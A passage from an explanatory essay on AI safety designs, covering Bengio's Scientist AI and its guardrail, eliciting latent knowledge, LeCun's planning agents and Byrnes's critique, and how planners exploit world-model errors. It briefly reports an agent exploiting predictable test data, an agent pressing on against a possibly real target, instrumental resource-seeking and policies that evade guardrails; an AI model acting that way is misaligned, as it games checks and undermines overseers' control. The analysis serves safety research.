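- The *evaluation gap* lies between what the software does in the model and what the checks detect.

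A sound proof closes the evaluation gap because it covers every case the model allows, while tests cover only some. Dalrymple expects this to make proof checkers harder to exploit than ordinary tests when developers use them to train AI. But a system could still exploit the other two gaps. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that had to speed up a data store. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's program kept only the starting number and regenerated the rest on demand, which made the store six times faster. Nobody had written down the requirement that the store keep whatever its users give it, so a proof that the program met the written requirements would also have missed the problem.

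People can't certify that the model gap is closed, because reasoning within the model can't reveal everything the model leaves out. A more detailed model has the same problem. Testing in the real world helps, but some conditions are too rare or dangerous to test, and others don't exist yet. The requirement gap is just as hard to close, because people often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it, and their wishes change as they learn. A program trained to predict their judgements could agree with every past judgement and still be wrong about a new case.

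Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for bounded settings. Suppose a circuit only has to add any two 8-bit numbers correctly, dropping any carry beyond eight bits, in a world that consists of ideal logic gates. The model can include all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. A designer can then certify that both gaps are closed, but only for this one property. If she also cares how fast the circuit is or whether it overheats, she needs a larger model, which may have gaps of its own.

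The cold room falls between the circuit and the open world. Its requirement is nearly as simple as the circuit's, but its model depends on doors, staff and the power supply. ARIA's software targets are closer to the circuit, but ARIA is still paying for a team of attackers because the specification may be incomplete, real attackers may find routes that the model omits, and assumptions about the underlying hardware and software may fail.

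For open settings, Krentsel and colleagues propose narrowing the gaps continually by releasing software to a few users first, watching what happens, and revising the requirements, the model or the tests whenever people reject the result. A hospital that loses one batch of vaccines to a power cut can correct its assumption about failures and run the proof again. But if the first serious mistake could be irreversible, as Wiener feared, the model must describe the danger correctly before anyone has seen it happen.

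## Can an AI be trained to predict consequences honestly?

Nobody can write an auditable model of the consequences of most actions an AI agent could take in the open world. A trained network could forecast those consequences instead, but its forecasts would be useful only if they weren't biased towards some goal. A network biased towards a particular outcome might understate the risks of a plan that led to it, and designers who relied on its forecasts would approve the wrong objective.

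*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the *Scientist AI*, a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that the Scientist AI's central component would be safe.

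Proponents of the Scientist AI trace hidden goals in today's chatbots to two stages of training. Developers first train a network to continue text that people wrote for their own purposes, so it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward the network for answers that raters like. The Scientist AI would replace both stages.

### Claims and facts

The raw training data would be much the same as today's, but software would first mark each record as either a fact or a *communication act*, a step called *contextualization*. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. If a hospital's press office writes that patients it turns away find care elsewhere, the data will contain the fact that the press office wrote this, without marking the claim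 itself as true or false.

The central component, the *Predictor*, has to estimate the answer from all the evidence. Suppose it initially assigns the claim a probability of 50%. The press office would make the claim with a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false, so the press release raises the odds only from 1 to 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which is a probability of 53%. A follow-up survey is better evidence. Suppose it would support the claim with a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. A supportive result would then multiply the odds by 8, to 9, which is a probability of 90%.

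If a thousand websites copied the press release, they would give the Predictor almost no additional evidence for its claim, although they would make an ordinary language model more likely to repeat it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) gives the example of an internet full of assertions that the Earth is flat. The Predictor would learn more about the people who make these assertions, but it would not necessarily assign a higher probability to the Earth being flat.

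Many subjects, such as what people want, have few direct measurements but many claims about them. To keep the Predictor from learning only what people say about these subjects, the training process must always include the truth of a claim among the possible explanations for why somebody made it. The network then has to assign a probability to the claim being true.

A statement of value, such as "Red is the best colour", is likewise recorded as something someone said. Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth. The Predictor could estimate how many patients will go untreated, but people would still have to decide how much that matters.

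So far, contextualization has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. It is also hard to separate factual records from communication acts, since a faulty instrument produces false measurements. The proposed software would treat doubtful records as communication acts, and Bengio and colleagues accept that it would sometimes make mistakes.

### Training towards a posterior

The Predictor's answer to a question y in context x should approach the *Bayesian posterior*, which is the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach from the same starting assumptions and data:

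Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is the fixed dataset of n records. The *prior* P₀ assigns a probability to every possible causal model of the world before the system receives any data. It might favour models with short descriptions. Training reduces a loss J that is zero only when all the Predictor's answers, Q(y | x), equal the posterior probabilities. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible, so the Predictor can only approximate it.

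The Predictor can answer a question immediately or first use a second network, the *Explainer*, which generates hypotheses about unobserved facts that might bear on the question. If the question is whether a patient will go untreated, the Explainer might generate the hypothesis that the nearest other hospital is full. The Predictor might assign this a probability of 70%, and put the chance that the patient goes untreated at 90% if it is true and 30% if it is false. Its answer is the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%. If all the Predictor's probabilities were exact, it would get the same answer whatever hypothesis the Explainer generated. Since they aren't, good hypotheses can improve the answer, and people can inspect the hypotheses.

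Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest", even if it is wrong, when it depends on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on the effects it might have.

### Consequence-invariant training

Rewarding a system for accuracy can give it a reason to influence events. Suppose a Predictor publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 30%, customers stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it is 30% or more, they withdraw their money and the bank has a 98% chance of failing. Forecasts of 5% and 98% are therefore both correct. But if developers score forecasts against later events by squared error, the expected error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the first and only 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the second. Training would favour the 98% forecast, even though publishing it makes the bank far more likely to fail, because the outcome is then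 easier to predict.

*Consequence-invariant* training rules out such feedback. The loss, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep must not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, and is penalised if its forecasts differ from the posterior. If developers later observe the effects of its answers, they may add them to the dataset for a future training run as ordinary records. But they must not keep one version over another because it did better after release, although a company would naturally do this.

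Liang and colleagues' hindsight training for chatbots deliberately breaks this rule by rewarding a chatbot for the simulated results of its advice. The two methods could work together, with a consequence-invariant Predictor simulating the results and a separate chatbot learning from them.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Let σ be any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ and every question that it covers,

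Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

In other words, the Predictor treats equivalent futures interchangeably. The paper proves that the posterior has this property, but a half-trained Predictor usually won't, so the requirement applies to the training process. A training process is consequence-invariant if reshuffling the futures before and after an update leaves the probability of that update unchanged.

The paper illustrates the idea with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the Predictor's forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a Predictor could use its forecasts to steer the number. If the Predictor is consequence-invariant, however, any downward push at +3 requires an equal upward push at −3, so it can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides. It could still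 hold the number near zero, because doing so is consistent with this mirror symmetry. How much protection the definition gives in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist there, which the paper leaves open.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even if the Predictor has no reason to prefer 98%, something has to decide which forecast about the bank to publish. During training, the Predictor answers only hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the published figure were 10%. Each of these has a single correct answer. The decision belongs to the *Scaffold*, the ordinary program code around the Predictor, which looks for a figure q that remains correct after publication:

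q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

For the bank, the Scaffold finds two forecasts, 5% and 98%. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that the design moves the ambiguity from the Predictor to the Scaffold. The Scaffold must choose between the forecasts by written criteria, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm, so that people can audit the choice.

Sometimes no figure would be accurate once published. Suppose that people avoid an emergency department if the published chance of overcrowding is 50% or more, which cuts the real chance to 20%. If the published chance is lower, enough people turn up to raise the real chance to 80%. The Scaffold would have to publish the least inaccurate figure, about 50%, which would still be wrong by about 30 percentage points.

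The method also requires good predictions about the effects of forecasts that nobody makes. If the published figure for the bank is 5%, no one learns what would have happened if it had been 50%. Fornasiere and colleagues say that how to answer such questions accurately is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating simple situations in which forecasts affect events, and adding the results to the training data.

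*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) studies how to use language models safely as predictors. The paper assumes that a pure predictor is *myopic*, meaning that it makes each prediction as good as it can and never gives a worse answer now to make later predictions easier. Such a predictor wouldn't take over the world's computers to improve its forecasts. But myopia alone doesn't determine how the predictor would behave in the bank example, where a single answer can make itself true. That also depends on whether training ever rewarded the predictor for events that its own answers caused.

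### The guardrail threshold

Before the Scaffold releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a harmful event, H, with and without the release. The Scaffold then compares the *log-odds*, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release the answer)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold it))

The context, c, can include earlier questions. The Scaffold abstains if Δ is at least α, a threshold the designers choose. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7, and the Scaffold would abstain under any reasonable threshold.

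Measuring changes in log-odds gives very different results for small risks than the rule in Ammann's safety specification, which limits the increase in probability. Suppose that α is 0.5. An answer that raises a risk from one in a million to two in a million has a Δ of 0.69, so the Scaffold withholds it. An answer that raises a risk from 50% to 60% has a Δ of only 0.41, so the Scaffold allows it. A limit of one percentage point would allow the first answer and block the second. The paper sets a floor under very small probabilities, so changes below it would not count. Log-odds are well suited to rare catastrophes, but designers would need a much lower threshold where harm is already likely.

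The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but a doctor who asks whether two drugs interact and gets no reply may have to guess.

Designers can describe H in ordinary words. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio contrasted this with formal verification, which needs a mathematical definition of harm. If a description has several plausible meanings, he expects the Predictor to hedge between them, which will usually lead to a refusal. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* suggests that if the Predictor gives a range of probabilities, the guardrail can use the highest and then release the answer, abstain or refer the decision elsewhere.

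Designers still have to define harm correctly. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of H that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that H doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. But a guardrail can't block harms that designers leave out of the definition. If a hospital defined H as injury through a medical error, its guardrail would allow the scheduler to turn complex cases away.

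An agent may also mistake a forecast of low risk for evidence that it has followed the correct procedure. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a video. When another system's guardrail predicted zero risk, the agent concluded that it had met all the procedural conditions and took the step it had already planned.

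### What the safety bound shows

Random variation in training could still produce a Predictor that understates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if its answers, even behind the guardrail, would together raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe. The posterior, Pₙ, supplies the probabilities for this test. Their main theorem is

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

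To define the two factors, they sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss, J. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of a band. For example, if one in a billion random Predictors in the worst band is dangerous, and training multiplies the share in any band by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

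The proof takes a few lines. If the dangerous share is below some limit in every band, it is below that limit overall. The theorem is therefore only as reassuring as the reasons for thinking both factors are small.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to gradually harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each of the 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all of them occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, so any concentration on them would have to be accidental.

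But errors in a neural network are seldom independent. One bad generalisation, such as treating warm language as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one Predictor in 100 had this flaw, the relevant figure would be 1%, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous Predictors may be much more common if the loss barely penalises the errors that matter. In the interview, Bengio called a bad outcome "astronomically unlikely". The paper is more cautious. It describes the claim that R_shell is small as a conjecture that nobody has formally established for specific scenarios. Researchers can't calculate either factor in practice. They could refute the conjecture by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

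For readers who doubt the claim about C_bad, the paper offers a simpler result. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it will be safe if the posterior is safe behind the same guardrail. The posterior's safety is another assumption, since individually acceptable answers can together create a large risk. If 500 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and these increases accumulated, a 1% risk would become 60%.

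The argument covers only harm that comes from hidden goals in the Predictor. It excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power, misuse of correct answers, rigged data, questions written to trick the system, and interactions between several Predictors. Because the posterior is the standard of safety, the theorem offers no protection from hazards that the data do not reveal. The hospital scheduler's designer believed that 90% of the patients turned away would return. If no record showed what became of them, an honest Predictor might give the same estimate, or at best report uncertainty. Honest training can remove hidden goals as a source of error, but the designer would still need someone to collect the missing data.

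### Progress towards a working system

No published experiment has yet tested a trained Predictor. In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experimental study, on a different subject. In that study, researchers disturbed the internal signals of existing language models while the models read a sentence, and found that the models could easily tell which sentence was affected. This result is relevant to whether a model could notice that it is in training, but not to whether the Scientist AI would work.

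Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and that they plan to test each component at increasing scales. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans to build a rough early version, which probably won't meet all the conditions of the theory. It would first be used as a guardrail for other companies' agents. He expects a guardrail to need less computing power than the agent it checks, because it specialises in predicting harm. A full agent built on the same principles would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which LawZero can't afford.

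### The diamond and the camera

A guardrail needs the Predictor's information about the world, but the Predictor's outputs may not contain it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* in a 2021 report. In their example, as Hubinger and colleagues retell it, a network predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the video can look the same as if the diamond were still there. The network may represent the theft internally to predict the video, but its prediction still shows a diamond.

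The omission causes harm when someone uses the predictions to choose actions. Suppose that locking the vault gives a 95% chance that the camera will show a diamond, while letting in an accomplice with a convincing photograph of one gives 99%. A planner that maximises the chance of seeing a diamond will let in the accomplice.

Training a network to answer questions about the diamond may not make it answer honestly. People can supply correct answers only when they can tell where the diamond is. In those cases, a network that reports what a person would conclude from the video scores as well as one that reports the truth. The two would differ only when the video misleads people, which is when the answer matters most.

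The Scientist AI uses the same language for observations and hidden facts, so people could ask it how likely it is that the diamond is in the vault, not just what a guard would say. Bengio and colleagues expect "the diamond is in the vault" to keep its ordinary meaning because the phrase has to fit measurements, paraphrases, translations and claims from many sources at once. The Explainer must also state the facts it relies on, and those statements affect the loss.

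This would probably work where there is plenty of good evidence about diamonds. It is less convincing for a kind of tampering that has never been detected, because no record would distinguish "the diamond is there" from "experts would conclude that it is there". The paper proposes testing whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations, but a Predictor that had learned the second meaning could also pass those tests.

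A network may hold knowledge that it can't express in words. As of July 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered this problem "not fully resolved". They argue that their safety bound doesn't need a full solution, because a Predictor that used such knowledge to cause harm would still have to make many coordinated errors. Their reply depends on the argument that such errors are rare.

### Aiming at a concept inside the model

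Researchers could instead try to read the answer from the network's internal representations. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that a complete understanding of a system's world model would make this possible and let developers define an objective in terms of a concept in that model. For example, they could reward a system when its world model represented the diamond as present, whatever the camera showed.

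The post describes three ways to use such a concept. Developers could retrain the existing system to pursue it. They could keep only the world model and train a new policy on top, which would avoid any goals the old system had acquired. Or they might write the planning program by hand. The world model might then stop improving, though the author expects developers could add a way to update it without much difficulty.

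This plan works best if a network stores what it knows about a subject in one place, and the evidence for that is mixed. The post cites an experiment in which researchers edited a language model to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then talked about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. If facts about a patient's health were scattered in the same way, an objective aimed at one representation of "recovered" might miss others that conflicted with it. The post argues that more capable systems will need a unified model, since events in one area often affect another.

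### Working with observations alone

Hubinger and colleagues look for safe ways to use a predictor when nobody can read its hidden knowledge. They compare a language model to the network in the vault, and the process that collects text from the internet to the vault's camera. A prompt serves as evidence that a certain text exists, and the model predicts what text would accompany it. For example, a user could supply a record of a researcher starting a project and ask for a record of the results a year later. To produce that record, the model would have to predict what the researcher did in between.

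The user controls only the observation, and the model infers what explains it. In an example from Hubinger and his coauthors, a model is told that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, the model might infer that he went home to his family, but if its training data show that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that an earthquake made him leave.

A wrong explanation can be dangerous. If a user asks for a brilliant scientific paper from the future, the model may infer that an AI system probably wrote it, and imitate what that system would write, even if the system is malign. Hubinger and colleagues recommend adding details that make a human author more likely, such as a web address, though these are also observations that someone could have faked. They consider this approach the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better performance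 from such models, but don't recommend using it directly for planning. The Scientist AI is more ambitious, because it is meant to supply the facts that planning requires.

### Search and planning loops

Critics question whether a system can predict well without pursuing goals. Good scientists choose experiments, look things up and follow promising ideas, all of which involve searching for something. Bengio and colleagues would leave such work to the Scaffold or to people. The Predictor may use a tool to get information for the current question, but training must not teach it to influence the world through tools. If a network learns to choose tools, it should be judged by whether it improves the Predictor's fit to the posterior.

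That is still a goal, though a narrow one. The Explainer also searches for helpful ideas, and Fornasiere and colleagues accept that it might produce misleading or self-serving arguments. They rely on the Predictor to judge each argument neutrally, much as a teacher can check a proof without trusting the student. But proofs are often much easier to check than to find, and other arguments may not be. An argument about the effects of a new hospital policy may contain only true statements and omit the one that matters, and the Predictor would have to notice the omission. The design therefore reduces the need for goal-directed search inside the Predictor, but it doesn't show that an unsophisticated judge can supervise a sophisticated search.

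The other worry is that people will turn an honest Predictor into an agent. A short program could query the Predictor for the probability that each of many actions would achieve a goal, then carry out the action with the highest probability. Bengio agrees, and told 80,000 Hours that he intends to build an agent this way himself. He worries that a policy trained separately from the guardrail could learn to find actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. He proposes using one network as both the policy and the guardrail, training it not to pursue actions whose risks it is unsure about, and rejecting questions where its estimates are unreliable. He thinks it is hopeless to defend against somebody who builds an agent to defeat the guardrail. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover agents of either kind.

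LawZero would restrict public access to prevent misuse. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting users ask only factual questions, and none about how agents would behave. These limits would stop someone from asking what an expert chemist would do to make a drug, but they wouldn't stop a planning loop, which needs only factual questions about what each action would cause. To block the loop, a guardrail would have to detect harm in the individual questions or in the pattern they form.

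*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that if a guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent it checks, developers have little reason to use somebody else's untrusted agent at all. Bengio partly accepts this by planning an agentic version. Until that version exists, a less capable guardrail could still catch some harmful actions, and *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining it with independent verification and operational controls.

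An agent built from an honest Predictor would still need a good objective. Like the hospital scheduler, it would turn away patients with complex cases if its only objective were to reduce the average wait. The Predictor could also predict how many of those patients would go untreated, if the managers thought to ask before starting the loop.

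## What happens when an agent plans with a wrong world model?

A planning agent picks the action whose predicted results score best under its objective, so a wrong prediction can lead it to do harm even if the objective is right. The theorems on proxy rewards assume a faulty objective but an exact world model. Most real agents will have flaws in both, since they learn their world models from limited data.

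### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed an influential design for a planning agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The agent works in a loop:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings.
2. An *actor* proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that these actions would lead to.
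4. A *cost* module gives the predicted states a number, which is higher for worse states.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the cost, and the agent repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds no further improvement.
6. The agent carries out the first action or the first few, then starts again from what it observes.

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that minimising total cost is mathematically equivalent to maximising total reward, so the cost is an objective with its sign reversed.

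The cost module has two parts, the *intrinsic cost* and the *critic*. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so training can't change it. It covers immediate problems such as a low battery or damage to the robot, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The critic is a network that learns to estimate how much intrinsic cost will follow from a given state. It lets the agent account for consequences beyond the last state it predicts.

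LeCun's lecture slides *World Models* (2026) separate the task from the safety terms, which he calls guardrail objectives. If ŝₜ is the predicted state after t actions, the agent looks for the actions a₁ to a_T with the lowest

task(ŝ_T) + Σₜ guardrail(ŝₜ)

The task cost depends on the final state, while the guardrail cost applies to every state along the way. Suppose a hospital robot is taking medicine to intensive care. Its task cost is the length of the trip in minutes, and its guardrail cost is 1,000 times the predicted probability of hitting someone. At full speed, the trip takes 3 minutes with a 0.4% risk, so the total cost is 3 + 4 = 7. At walking pace, it takes 5 minutes with a 0.01% risk, so the total is 5 + 0.1 = 5.1. The robot chooses walking pace because the total is lower, although nobody has trained it to slow down in corridors.

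For longer tasks, LeCun proposes planning at several levels. In his example, someone in a New York office wants to get to Paris. The top level predicts in coarse terms that reaching the airport will bring them closer, and the level below works out how to reach the street and find a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails. Coarse predictions can extend further into the future because they leave out detail.

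### The case that planning makes AI controllable

LeCun contrasts this design with agents built on language models, which he describes as going straight from a situation to an action. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without doing so "might be dangerous" (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). LeCun (2024) had already called for systems that are controllable and safe by design rather than by fine-tuning. In a Paris lecture, he gave large language models as the example of safety by fine-tuning (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). His company, AMI Labs, says its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails".

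Guardrails are attractive because a planner applies them to every choice, in any situation its world model can represent. A fine-tuned model learns to behave well from examples, and may not do so in unfamiliar situations. Operators can also change a planner's behaviour without retraining it on new examples. If the hospital wants a more cautious robot, it can raise the weight on collisions from 1,000 to 10,000.

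Language models can forecast consequences when something prompts them to, as the test based on the Volkswagen scandal showed, so LeCun overstates the contrast between them and his design. The more important difference is that in his design a forecast comes before every action and always affects the choice. In Anthropic's replayed security tests, one system often acknowledged that its target might be real but went ahead anyway. A planner with a suitable guardrail would have counted that possibility against the action.

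According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that recent security incidents involving AI agents had mainly exposed weak safeguards. He thinks better architecture and safety engineering can control the risk. But a guardrail could have stopped those attacks only if someone had written it to cover real companies' computers.

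### Who writes the guardrails

The main objection to LeCun's design is that it does not specify the hardest part of the objective. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, collects every passage on the intrinsic cost in the 2022 paper and finds only short lists of examples, including pain, hunger, curiosity, and pleasure at seeing people happy.

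Byrnes argues that several of these drives, including hunger, would make an agent harder to control. If an agent's cost rises when its battery runs low, and it predicts that people might not recharge it, it can lower the predicted cost by making sure it never has to ask them. Many other goals have the same effect, because power and resources help with almost anything. AI researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. Removing hunger would not solve the problem, because an agent that wants to design a better solar cell also benefits from resources.

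The kinder drives are hard to specify for a different reason. Byrnes imagines developers who pay people to label video frames according to whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. The developers train a network to predict the labels, then freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost. The robot might then score very well by strapping people into beds and giving them endless heroin so that they thank it for continuing. The network was never trained on such a scene, and the critic has never evaluated a plan that leads to one. A planner that searches widely will tend to find plans that either one scores too favourably.

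Byrnes argues that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost to make the design safe. He does not say that the design can't work. One reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture that might help. The objection is weakest for narrow tasks. AMI Labs wants to work on industrial process control, robotics and healthcare, where engineers can often list the main hazards, much as they could for the cold room.

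Even a well-written guardrail depends on what the world model represents. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent doesn't drift towards bad behaviour, but the inputs to that cost come from the perception module and the world model, which both keep learning. If training changes how they represent a person, the fixed cost may no longer respond to one. De Blanc's agent had the same problem when its corridor changed from four positions to five. Developers could also freeze the representation, but the agent would then stop learning new ways to describe the world.

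LeCun's preferred kind of world model also discards details that are hard to predict. Meta AI gives the example of the leaves on roadside trees, which a driver can ignore. A child running into the road is hard to predict too. The design can represent several possible futures, so a planner could check its guardrail against one in which a child runs out, but only if the model has kept the information that children sometimes run into the road.

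### Why planners find a model's errors

A model that is right about nearly everything can still lead to a bad plan, because the planner picks the plan the model rates highest, which may be one it overrates. Suppose the hospital robot considers a third route, a side corridor with a freshly mopped floor, but its world model has learned only from dry floors.

| Plan | Time | Predicted risk | Predicted cost | Real risk | Real cost |
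|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor, walking pace | 5 min | 0.01% | 5.1 | 0.01% | 5.1 |
| Main corridor, full speed | 3 min | 0.4% | 7 | 0.4% | 7 |
| Side corridor, full speed | 2 min | 0.1% | **3** | 2% | 22 |

The robot picks the only one of the three plans that the model gets wrong. If the model had instead overestimated the risk in the side corridor, the robot would have taken the main corridor and lost a few minutes at most. An error that makes a plan look worse than it is usually leads the planner to reject it, which limits the damage, while an error that makes a plan look better leads the planner to choose it. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues likewise warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically.

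The more plans an agent compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one it chooses. Suppose that all the available plans are equally good, and that the model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best out of 10 will be overestimated by 1.5 on average. This rises to 3.2 for 1,000 plans and 4.9 for a million. The individual estimates are unbiased, but choosing the highest one favors plans whose errors are positive. The effect is smaller when the plans differ greatly in real value, because the plan that looks best is then more likely to be one of the best. Long plans make the problem worse because each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate.

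These errors can persist even when developers use the model only during training. In a common method, developers train a policy inside the world model and then run it without the model. Wang and colleagues note that such a policy can retain biases it learned from imagined experience. For example, a robot trained on imagined dry floors would still drive too fast on wet ones.

### Scoring states that never occur

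A flawed model may also predict states that are impossible in reality, and a reward function that is correct for the real world may score them wrongly. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) showed this with a simple video game called Shooter. The player loses 1 point for each bullet fired, and gains 20 for hitting the centre of a target or 10 for hitting another part. A target explodes when hit.

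In a shooting game, the agent's world model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of pixels around it. If the patch is too small to include both the bullet and the far side of the target, the model can't predict the explosion correctly and produces a garbled image. The real game never produces that image, so data from the game can't show what reward it should get. A reward function could give it any value and still be correct for every state that can occur in the game.

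One reward function Talvitie tested was "perfect" in that it detected the explosions that appear in the real game and awarded the right number of points. In the model's predictions, the explosions had the wrong shape, so the function gave no points for hitting a target but still deducted one for firing. Planning failed even though the game's rules and the reward function were simple and correct.

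Talvitie's solution was to run the model and the real game side by side with the same actions. If the game awards 20 points at the moment when the model shows a garbled explosion, the reward function learns to give the garbled image 20 points. Let sₜ be the real state at step t, zₜ the imagined one, R the real reward and R̂ the learned one. Talvitie proved that the average error in an action's predicted value is at most

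Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · E|R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|

where γ is the discount for later steps. The proof assumes a world without chance, and predictions that follow a sequence of actions chosen without looking at the state. Nothing in the formula requires the imagined states to be right, as long as they receive the right rewards. In tests averaged over 50 trials, an agent with this reward function, and with a world model trained to keep long predictions stable, did about as well as one that planned with a perfect model.

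A hard-wired cost that is correct for the real world may be wrong for the states a flawed model predicts. Talvitie corrected this mismatch by letting training adjust the reward, but LeCun rules out such adjustment for the intrinsic cost. LeCun's critic can learn, but it learns from remembered states rather than the model's inaccurate predictions. Talvitie's method also needs correct rewards for real states. A video game provides these automatically, whereas a hospital would have to rely on people's judgements.

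### How truthful feedback can spoil a forecast

Feedback that is meant to improve a world model can damage it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, using a simulated robot arm that pushes a small cube past an object that must not be touched. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters read a description of the scene and the push, then gave probabilities for 12 possible outcomes. Nine of these counted as hazards because the cube fell or something touched the protected object.

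The researchers simulated every push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, so they knew how often each outcome occurred. At first the model was accurate, and its estimates of hazard risk were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on scenes it hadn't seen in training.

Shi and colleagues then trained the model further with comparisons. For each comparison, a program chose which of two descriptions was closer to the actual outcome of a push. This is a form of hindsight feedback, and it was always truthful. They fitted the model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry rule, which chatbot developers also use to turn people's choices into scores. Training moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that hadn't occurred in any of the 80 simulations of that push.

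As a simplified example, suppose the cube ends up on the left half the time, on the right half the time, and never in the middle. When the judge compares "left" with "middle", "left" wins if the cube went left. If the cube went right, "middle" wins because it is closer to the right than "left" is. Each description therefore wins half of these comparisons, and the same is true of the other two pairs. The Bradley–Terry rule then gives each description a probability of one third, even though "middle" is never true. The model has learned how often each description wins, not how often it comes true, and more comparisons would not correct the error.

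A training method that took the judge's rule into account avoided the problem. Using the same comparisons, it put no more than 1.4 percentage points on such outcomes. In the simplified case, it would treat "middle" as beating "left" only when the cube has gone right. Developers can use this method with human judges only if they know how those judges decide.

The effect on decisions was much smaller than the effect on probabilities. The robot carried out a push if the predicted risk was below a threshold that the researchers had chosen before the feedback. Afterwards it rejected too many safe pushes, which lowered its utility by about 3.2 percentage points per decision on the scenes used in training and 1.3 to 1.8 on new ones. When Shi and colleagues excluded four physically impossible outcomes, about 29 points of misplaced probability remained, but the average utility loss fell below 1 point.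 Choosing a new threshold removed the loss, but required the real probabilities that the comparisons were supposed to replace.

The error made this robot too cautious, probably because most of the outcomes on the list were hazards. If most had been safe, the same distortion could have made the robot miss a danger. Shi and colleagues tested only one task, one model and one judge, so their result shows that the problem exists but doesn't show how common it is.

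### Errors that confirm themselves

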